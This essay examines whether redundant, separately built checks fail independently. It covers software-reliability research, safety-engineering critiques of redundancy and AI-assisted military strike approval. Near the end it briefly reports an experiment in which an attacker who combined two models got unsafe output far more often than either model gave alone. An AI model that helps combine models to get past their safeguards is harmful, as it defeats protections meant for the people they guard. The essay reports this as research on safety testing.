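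They also worked through a case with a majority vote. No input caused more than 10% of versions to fail, about 99% of inputs caused no failures, and a single version failed about twice in 10,000 uses. Voting among five versions cut failures about a hundredfold, but the cut would have been more than 100,000-fold if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion uses took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

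Majority voting makes errors more likely on any input that more than half of all versions get wrong. The water tanker that an image model mistakes for a launcher 60% of the time is one such input. As more versions are added, the system's failure rate approaches the share of these inputs instead of zero. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a system of seven versions failed less often than any larger one. An average error rate below one half doesn't guarantee that voting helps, but they proved that it helps on average whenever no input causes more than half the versions to fail.

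The logic of a specification, as well as differences in difficulty between cases, can make programs fail together, according to Bishop (1995) in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. If an output is true whenever at least one of several conditions is true, a program that wrongly reports one condition as false gives the wrong output only when all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated mistakes will therefore fail on the same inputs. If the correct output is false 1% of the time, they fail together about 100 times as often as independence predicts. The Launch Interceptor Program has many OR connectors, and Bishop estimates that the effect there could be a factor of ten to a hundred. An experiment that uses this specification may therefore overstate how strongly failures are linked in other software.

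### Checks with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population, so that both teams find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in their 1989 paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They let a designer build one version by method A and the other by method B, for example with different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

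P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than two independent checks.

Adding a check that uses a different method helps more when the two checks' hard cases overlap less. In the table below, checks A and B each have a 50% chance of approving a wrong strike that is among the 1% hardest for that check, and they never err on the rest. Alone, each check approves 1 wrong strike in 200.

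| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Wrong strikes both approve | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 400 | 100 times as many |
| Half | 1 in 800 | 50 times as many |
| One tenth | 1 in 4,000 | 10 times as many |
| One hundredth | 1 in 40,000 | the same |
| None | none | better |

The two checks do as well as independent ones only if they share no more than a hundredth of their hard cases, which is hard to achieve. But if they share a tenth, the pair is already ten times as safe as two checks of the same kind. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case, and any real difference between the methods improves on it if their average quality is the same.

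Negative covariance occurs in practice. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up experiment, researchers switched on faults in pairs and counted how often both caused a failure at once. Some pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. In the strongest negative cases, the fault in one program always produced a 1 and the fault in the other always produced a 0, so at least one program was right every time. Similarly, a check that errs only by refusing and a check that errs only by approving cannot both be wrong about the same strike.

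Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they found positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's data. Detecting negative covariance took dozens of programs, more than any real project will have.

Choosing the most different method can also increase the risk of failure. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a B version may fail so often on A's hard cases that pairing it with an A version is less safe than using two A versions. The theoretical case for diversity is also less clear under a majority vote. Littlewood and Miller constructed examples in which three versions written by different methods, all equally reliable on average, did worse in a two-out-of-three vote than three versions written by one method.

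Keeping teams apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, analysts in a strike chain who never speak to one another won't pass on their errors, but they also can't clear up a misunderstanding about which building the commander means.

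### One number for shared failures

Difficulty functions help explain why checks fail together, but few designers will ever know them. Safety analysts for industrial plants often use a simpler model with a single number, the beta-factor (β), which Littlewood discusses in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. β is the fraction of a channel's failures that it shares with the other channels. The model treats the remaining failures as independent.

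Suppose two channels can each shut down a reactor, and each fails once in 1,000 demands (a demand is an occasion when the plant needs a shutdown). If β is 5%, both fail from a shared cause with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Both fail by coincidence with probability (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.0000009. The total is about 51 failures per million demands. If the channels failed independently, the total would be 1 per million. The second channel is still well worth having because it makes a failed shutdown about 20 times less likely, though this is far short of the thousandfold improvement that independence would give.

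| β | Both channels fail, per million demands | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times |
| 10% | 101 | 10 times |
| 30% | 300 | 3.3 times |

Shared failures dominate the total even when β is small. When β is 5%, eliminating every unshared failure in both channels would only reduce the total from 51 to 50 per million. Adding a third channel exposed to the same shared causes would help just as little. The money is better spent on separating the channels, for instance by giving them different sensors or power supplies.

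In a strike chain, two checks in series work like the two shutdown channels, because either one can stop the action. The table therefore shows how often both would approve a wrong strike if each alone approves one wrong strike in 1,000.

Software can have a β above 5%. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which Anderson and others built a system with commercial programmers. When the main version failed, a backup version took over, which masked about 70% of the failures. The other 30% got through, as they would if β were about 30%.

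The beta-factor is an average, so it is of limited use to a military planner. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe a redundant program, because the chance of a shared error varies with the input. Two image models might share few errors in clear weather and most of their errors in smoke. A beta-factor measured in clear weather would then be much too low for a smoky battlefield.

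### Is a second version worth its cost?

Separately written versions improve reliability on average. Littlewood and colleagues reported that every controlled experiment they knew of had found this. The size of the improvement varies widely. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average group of three programs with a majority vote failed 19 times less often than the average single program. Bishop reports an improvement factor of only about 4 for a NASA experiment in which many programs contained nearly identical faults. A later flight-control experiment at the University of Iowa and the company Rockwell had better programs with fewer shared faults. Majority voting there improved reliability by a factor of about 13, or 58 if the voting system could also correct errors during a calculation.

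Individual groups varied widely around these averages. In the NASA experiment, between 60% and 80% of the possible groups of three programs masked every failure, depending on the operating conditions, while about one group in ten reduced failures by 20% or less. In Knight and Leveson's data, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A buyer gets only one group and won't know how reliable it is without testing it.

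The money for three versions of a program could instead pay for one very good version. Hatton compared these options in his 1997 paper "N-Version Design Versus One Good Version", using Boeing's single version for the 777 and Airbus's partial use of several versions as practical examples. He accepted that versions fail together, but argued that three versions of ordinary quality with a majority vote would still be more reliable than one version built with the best known methods for the same money. If the vote reduced failures by a factor of 19, the single version would have to fail 19 times less often than an ordinary one to match it. Hatton also expected the advantage of several versions to grow as software improved.

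Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested that last step. They simulated better programming by removing the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's 27 and recalculating the benefit of voting. The benefit fell from a factor of 19 to 7 with the four worst removed, then rose to 59 with ten removed. Removing the best programs instead lowered it to about 8. So far the trend supported Hatton.

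Their second data set came from the NASA experiment that Eckhardt and others reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. In that experiment, 60 programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace program, which were run under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. In this data set, voting helped less when the versions were more reliable. It improved reliability by factors of 12 and 64 in the two conditions where single versions failed most often, but by factors of only 2 to 5 in the other four.

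Littlewood and colleagues concluded that dependence between versions can rise or fall as quality improves, and that nobody can predict which. They conceded that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. The two sets of figures also measure different things, since the first compares better and worse programs while the second compares the same programs in easier and harder conditions. Hatton may still be right to prefer several versions, but the criticism removes the grounds for expecting their advantage to grow.

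Others think the budget is better spent on one good version. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, reports that Lui Sha compared one version with several in 2001, under a fixed budget of time and money, and almost always favoured a single reliable version. Pike also argues that having several versions improves reliability far too little to justify the cost, because even a small probability of shared faults removes most of the potential gain.

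Much of this disagreement depends on how soon further work on a single program stops making it much more reliable. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Once a project has reached that stage, a second version may improve reliability more than another year of debugging would, but while the first version still has obvious faults, fixing them takes less effort.

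Software has also become cheaper to write since Hatton and Sha made their comparisons. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. This helps Hatton's side of the argument only if the versions that models write are different enough. Someone also still has to write an unambiguous specification, build the part that compares the answers, and decide what happens when they differ.

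### What testing can't show

A designer who can't assume that the checks fail independently has to measure how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli (1991) argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that this is impossible for the most demanding systems. They wrote about software that people's lives depend on, such as aircraft controls, and mentioned the arming of nuclear warheads as another example. Such systems must usually have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

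A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

Redundant versions of a program avoid this problem only if they can be assumed to fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion. A program that runs once a second would then fail about once in 100 million hours, and nobody would have to test any version to that standard. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculated, the same versions could give a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. To narrow that range, a tester has to measure the rate of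 joint failures. The system meets its target only if joint failures are at least as rare as the target requires, so measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system.

A test that finds no joint failures can be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing, or about 8,800 hours, would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who took this as evidence of independence would put the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times as high. Experiments can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but can't confirm it at the failure rates the most critical systems require.

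Testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 trials without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and that 46,000 give the same confidence for once in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of about 46,000 trials on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

Tests of this size can also expose heavy correlation if the tester gives both checks the same cases and records both answers to each one. In the example with 1% hard cases, both checks would approve about 11 or 12 of the same 4,600 wrong strikes. If the checks were independent, the tester would most likely see no wrong strikes approved by both.

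The test cases must also come up in the same proportions as in operations. That is easier to arrange for a reactor than for a war, because an opponent who learns which disguises work will use them more often. If convincing-looking wrong strikes rose from 1% to 10% of all wrong strikes, the same two checks would approve 1 in 40 wrong strikes instead of 1 in 400.

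## The case that added checks can make a system less safe

In a series arrangement, adding a check can't increase false approvals if nothing else changes, because it can only stop actions that the other checks would have passed. Critics of redundancy argue that other things do change, because a new safeguard can break and damage the rest, and because people behave differently when they feel protected. Safety engineers separately object that an accident can happen while every check works as intended, if nobody assigned the question that mattered to any of them.

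### Safety devices that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to intervene.

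Safety devices make a system more complex because they add parts to it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They accept his criticism of redundancy but point out that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. They would rather remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. Some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, help even when engineers didn't foresee the cause of the accident.

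Perrow's argument applies most directly to missile defence, because an interceptor launch is more tightly coupled than a planned strike, which staff can postpone. As AI shortens the time between steps, the argument applies more to planned strikes too.

### An extra part that brings down the rest

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. One danger is that a new component may disable all the others.

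Sagan illustrates this with jet engines, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine may keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it may also explode or start a fire that destroys the others. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine fails on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that makes the effect easy to see, the chance of losing an aircraft with n engines is 1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ.

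| Engines | One failure destroys everything | All engines stop separately | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.02% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.001% | 15.1% |

A plane is safer with two engines than with one, but more dangerous with three than with one. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis to decide to give the 777 two engines.

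A third engine can do harm even if far fewer than 40% of failures spread. With these engines, it makes the aircraft safer only if less than about 8% do. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, that limit drops to about 0.1%. The more reliable the existing parts are, the less an extra one can improve safety and the more its side effects matter.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, replied that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman separates failures that one component induces in another from failures that share an external cause. This distinction is useful for military checks because induced failures are worse. If a case is so hard that two reviewers both misjudge it, the second reviewer has not helped but has done no damage. In an induced failure, the added check causes another check to fail when it would otherwise have worked.

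For example, a command might add an AI tool that summarizes each target folder for the reviewers. If the tool wrongly writes that no civilians live nearby, a reviewer who would have found them in the raw imagery may not look at it. A tool that can only approve or refuse, and can't alter what the other reviewers see, doesn't create this risk.

Adding a guard adds the risk that the guard is an insider threat, just as adding an engine adds the risk that it explodes. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel at Stanford, Sagan describes the 1984 assassination of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. After death threats, her security service added guards. One of the new guards and a long-trusted one, Beant Singh, conspired to be on duty together and shot her.

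### How people respond to a backup

Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, which results from diffusion of responsibility. People do less because they believe others will make up for it. Sagan thinks the technical literature overlooked shirking because engineers usually study parts that are unaware of each other, whereas people in an organisation know who else is on duty.

Shirking has to be quite severe before a second reviewer does more harm than good. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 10% of wrong strikes. Two reviewers who err independently do worse than this only if each misses more than about 32%, over three times the original rate, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. The threshold is lower if their errors are correlated. If half of the wrong strikes that one reviewer misses also get past the other, the pair does worse once each misses more than 20%.

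A theoretical paper, *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable, even when budget is not a constraint, because each new member leads the others to put in less effort. The loss stays small, however, if a slight drop in effort makes the work much less of a burden. How much reviewers actually slacken is a question for experiments.

The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan cites research on laws that required childproof caps on aspirin bottles. Child poisonings increased because parents began to leave the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

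He also applies the idea to the Challenger accident. Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had two rubber seals, and the second was supposed to hold if the first one leaked. Thiokol's four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. But the cold had made both seals less resilient. Others emphasize pressure to keep to the schedule or, like the sociologist Diane Vaughan, official procedures that had made a known risk seem acceptable. These explanations can all be partly true, since a manager who wants to launch will find it easier to agree if there seems to be a backup.

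In a command chain, overcompensation would mean proposing more strikes, or more doubtful ones, because the checks seem good. If a new check halves the rate of false approvals but the command then proposes twice as many mistaken strikes, the command will carry out as many of them as before, even though the checks' error rate looks better. The tenfold rise in targets that CSIS attributes to Maven may have nothing to do with confidence in checks, but at ten times the pace, each strike has to be a tenth as likely to be a mistake to keep the number of mistakes level.

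### How strong would these effects have to be?

Sagan explained how extra guards could backfire, but did not show that they do. Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that there was no public data on how strong these effects are, and that small changes in the assumptions change the conclusion.

In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, and then tried 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

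| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard makes security slightly worse, and adding a sixth makes the force useless. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think a force of six guards is useless.

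Bunn also gives reasons why adding guards might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, and one traitor among twenty guards matters less than one among five. But expanding quickly can mean longer shifts, weaker background checks and less training. Armed forces that add reviewers in a hurry could run into the same problems.

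Bunn proposes measuring the effect in mock attacks. American nuclear sites already hold them, using equipment similar to laser tag, but guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk. A command could run a similar test by adding deliberately wrong targets to the normal workload, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many get past one, two or three of them.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests all three of Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation. The conference version of the model starts with eight guards at two sites that need ten. Managers notice the gap after a delay and hire more guards, up to a budget limit. With no side effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

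The simulation supported two of the mechanisms. When guards could be infiltrators, the model's version of a common-mode failure, security rose at first and then fell before reaching its target. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators. Neither shirking nor overcompensation made the system backfire on its own, but both made infiltration more harmful. Shirking wasted guards, so managers had to hire more people. Overcompensation led managers to open new risky sites whenever security seemed good, so the guards never built up a safety margin and infiltration could eventually tip the system into decline.

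These results depend heavily on the numbers chosen. The managers can properly supervise only ten guards. When the force grows from ten to twelve, the chance that a given guard is an infiltrator jumps from 0.05% to 1%, and infiltration roughly doubles the number of guards the sites need. These assumptions make the system likely to backfire. Shirking is milder than in Sagan's example because no guard's effectiveness falls below 55%. Twelve guards are worth only 8.4 fully effective ones, but twenty are worth 11, so continued hiring makes up for the loss.

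The simulation's proposed remedy is more useful. Security reached the target when managers increased their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more of them. This suggests that a command adding reviewers or AI checks to a strike chain should also add people to audit them.

### When duplication works

Some organisations use extensive redundancy and have few accidents. Researchers such as La Porte, Consolini and Roberts studied American air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them high reliability organisations. They credited the good safety records to agreement on safety goals, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and redundancy. This seems to contradict Perrow, since a crowded flight deck is both complicated and dangerous.

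Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The researchers also watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. In war, the need for speed can conflict with safety, and Dulac and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, as a sign that combat reduces reliability. A strike chain that performs well in exercises may therefore do much worse in war.

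Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, asked when duplication is worth its cost to armed forces. Suppose a task is worth V, each unit succeeds with probability p, and a unit costs C. If the units fail independently and one success is enough, a second unit is worth adding when

(1 − p)pV > C.

The left side is the value of the cases where the first unit fails and the second succeeds. If the second unit works whenever the first fails, the condition becomes (1 − p)V > C, which is easier to meet. With p at 90% and V at 100, a second unit is worth up to 9 if it is independent and up to 10 if it always covers the first one's failures. The formula treats p as fixed, so a planner who takes Sagan seriously would have to subtract any harm the second unit does to the first.

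Duplication can also make people work harder. Blanken and Lepore describe how the United States founded the Livermore nuclear laboratory as a competitor to Los Alamos. When the navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, Los Alamos said it was impossible, but Livermore offered to deliver it in five years. That offer led to a successful test in 1962. Reviewers might likewise compete instead of shirking if their commander compared how many planted errors each caught.

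Another of their cases is a series arrangement in the early Soviet army, where every order needed a political commissar's countersignature to be valid. This protected the regime against disloyal officers but reduced commanders' freedom of action, a conflict that the Soviet leadership never resolved during the Second World War. Whether the trade was worthwhile depended on how much the regime had to fear from its own officers.

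### An accident with no failures

All these arguments concern checks that fail or people who become less careful. Leveson, who ran the 1986 software experiment with Knight, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that many accidents involve neither. In what she calls a component interaction accident, every component meets its requirements, so none has failed in the engineering sense, and the accident results from how the components affect one another.

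NASA's Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced brief false signals, which engineers had expected. The programmers had been told that signals from the legs meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered what would happen if the legs unfolded while the software was checking for a landing. Neither more reliable legs nor a second program written to the same requirements would have prevented the crash.

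The same thing could happen when a command splits the decision to strike into narrow questions. Suppose it plans to bomb a warehouse at 2 a.m. An image analyst confirms that the building holds rockets. A specialist estimates that the strike would kill no bystanders, because the street is empty at night, and a lawyer approves it on the basis of that estimate. A scheduling program then finds no aircraft free overnight and moves the strike to 11 a.m., when the street is a market. The program also checks the aircraft, fuel and weapons, which are all in order.

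Every answer is correct. The building holds rockets, the estimate is right for 2 a.m., the lawyer has applied the law properly to that estimate, and the aircraft is ready. But nobody is responsible for checking whether the approvals still hold at the new time. Three specialists with a majority vote would have produced the same estimate, because they too would have been estimating for 2 a.m.

Redundancy can't reduce errors that no question covers. Suppose 2% of wrong strikes involve such an error, and the checks miss 1% of the others. The system then approves about 3% of wrong strikes. Adding a second independent check for every question lowers this to 2.01%, and adding a third lowers it to 2.0001%. Using different kinds of models or reviewers doesn't help either, because they would still be answering the same questions.

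Adding the missing question would help, so Leveson's objection isn't an argument against all checks. But each new question adds more pairs of answers that could conflict. Five questions form 10 pairs, and the 15 conditions of the Launch Interceptor Program form 105. A command could make each approval lapse automatically if the time, place or weapon changes, instead of trying to anticipate every conflict. This works like the interlocks that Dulac and colleagues recommend as an alternative to redundancy.

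Reliability and safety can conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that operators sometimes prevent accidents by ignoring a procedure that is wrong for the situation. This makes them unreliable in the engineering sense but makes the system safer. A lawyer who happens to see the new schedule and objects to it goes beyond the assigned question. A program that receives only the harm estimate can't raise that objection, which is a real disadvantage of narrow checks.

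### From tested parts to a tested whole

Testers usually test each component of a complex system first. They then connect the components and test mainly the connections, relying on the earlier results for everything else. Richard and colleagues examined 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and concluded that AI agents undermine this method.

An agent's test results may no longer apply once agents work together, because each agent then receives whatever another has written instead of inputs that testers chose. The agents also write their messages as they go, often in ordinary language, so testers have no fixed list of connections to examine. An error can seem more authoritative as one agent after another passes it on. When a coordinating program replaces staff officers, the command loses the conversations in which those officers would have noticed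 that two valid plans conflict.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two AI models each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests when attacked separately. An attacker who used the two together got unsafe results 43% of the time. If the risks had only added up, the figure would have been below 6%. The experiment involved a deliberate attacker, not a military planning system, but it shows that two models together can be much less safe than either one alone.

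Testing the whole system is difficult because the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of agents and the results are noisy. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. If that variation hides the effect of rearranging the agents, testers can't show that the new arrangement is safe.

Richard and colleagues therefore recommend several narrower measures. Testers can run the same scenarios while varying how the agents are connected, and plant known faults at the handovers to see whether any later step catches them. In the warehouse example, a tester would change the strike time after the legal approval and see whether the strike still went ahead. Separate validation agents could inspect each message, but they would mainly catch malformed content. A correctly formatted schedule for 11 a.m. would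 probably pass. Any change in the set of agents should reopen the safety case because, in a line they quote, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They also want test results to have expiry conditions and any remaining risk to have a named owner.

They inferred these problems from how agents and test methods work, without testing a fielded system, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already deal with some of them. Many of the remedies are untried in military command.

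The remedy that best fits the warehouse case is a rule that software enforces just before an action. A program can easily block a strike whose scheduled time differs from the time in the harm estimate, but someone has to foresee that the time might change. The program can't enforce an instruction to keep civilian harm proportionate, because that is too vague to write as a rule.

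## Do separately written checks fail on the same cases?

Researchers have twice used the Launch Interceptor Program to test whether separately written checks fail independently. Students wrote the versions of the program for the first test, and AI coding agents wrote them for the second, forty years later. In both tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting among three versions still reduced failures, by a factor of 19 for the students' programs but only 3 for the agents'.

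### Twenty-seven student programs

Knight and Leveson gave the specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each student also got 15 worked examples for debugging.

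To enter the experiment, a program had to give the right answers on 200 random cases. Each program had its own set of cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. These outputs were the 225 entries of a 15-by-15 matrix, a list of 15 values and the launch decision.

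The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. Even the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right on 99% of cases. Each case represented an unusual radar event. If such events occurred every ten minutes, the test would represent about 20 years of use.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more of them would have failed on about 127 of the million cases. Instead, this happened on 1,255. The gap between the two numbers was 100.5 standard deviations (z = 100.5), and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

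Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because programs from different universities also failed together. In a million cases, one Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times, including on all 323 cases that the Virginia program got wrong. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once.

### Shared mistakes and shared failures

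Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the rest were individual slips. One student typed the wrong array index, which made the program fail 1,297 times.

The shared faults were subtler. Some conditions depend on the angle that three echoes form, and four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification required programs to compare numbers to six significant digits, and cosines barely change near 180 degrees. Angles of 179.95 and 179.98 degrees differ at six digits, while their cosines both round to −1. The mistake made more than one of the four programs fail on the same case only eight times.

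Another mistake was in testing whether three echoes lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the second echo is 180 degrees, or zero because the track doubles back. More than one student handled only one of these possibilities. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some apparently unrelated errors caused correlated failures because some inputs are hard for several parts of the solution to handle. This helps explain how eight programs could fail on one case when, by Bishop's count, no single fault appeared in more than four. A reviewer who finds no shared mistake in the code of two checks therefore can't conclude that they will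 fail on different cases.

Knight and Leveson suggested two reasons why so many of the faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may simply be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Or compilers and testing may catch individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings, so the faults that remain in a finished program are disproportionately shared. If the second explanation is right, testing each check more thoroughly makes it more reliable but also means that more of its remaining errors, as a proportion, are shared with the other checks.

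### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Chen, disputed the result, as did three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their findings.

The critics mainly complained that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process, and they believed a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Joseph called 200 acceptance cases completely unacceptable for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 cases were only a filter and that the students had tested their own programs first. The programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment at Avizienis's university, UCLA, although Knight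 and Leveson conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been harder. All the university experiments had relied on students, but professionals would not necessarily share fewer mistakes. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of programming experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for a later flight-control experiment at UCLA, though both programs were tiny by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and variables, which left programmers less freedom to differ.

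Another dispute was about what counts as a failure of the whole group. Joseph argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer. If they give different wrong answers, no majority forms. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it should has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether doing nothing is safe. Joseph's objection matters little for a single yes-or-no question, because all wrong answers are the same.

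Finally, the critics said that their own experiment had produced different results, with only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA papers reported no test of independence. The UCLA figures also fit the idea that testing removes individual slips before shared ones, since another identical pair turned up among only 11 faults found after acceptance. NASA's experiment with 20 versions, whose team included Kelly, did test independence and also rejected it.

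The critics' objection to the quality of Knight and Leveson's programs was stronger. Bishop counted about 3 faults per 1,000 lines in them. The later experiment at Iowa and Rockwell used the stricter process that Avizienis and Lyu had developed. After the final acceptance test, its programs had 0.05 faults per 1,000 lines, and 11 of the 12 had no known faults. Voting among such programs would nearly always give the right answer, whether or not their few failures were independent. But a buyer who picked just one would probably also get a program with no known faults, so much of the benefit came from the careful process.

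### The same test with AI agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 AI models running in five coding tools, which let a model write, run and correct its own code. Each combination of tool and model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, giving 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers, but no hint about which methods to use.

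Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case acceptance test. The other 21 attempts failed. In 12 of them the agent did not deliver what the task required, in five the program crashed, and in four it gave wrong answers. Shape of Code notes that the agents got no chance to repair rejected programs.

| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
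| Average failures per million cases | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Test statistic (z) | 100.5 | 29.2 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students'. The gap may be due more to the students' high error rate than to the agents' skill, since Shape of Code points out that human programmers in later experiments also made far fewer errors than the students did.

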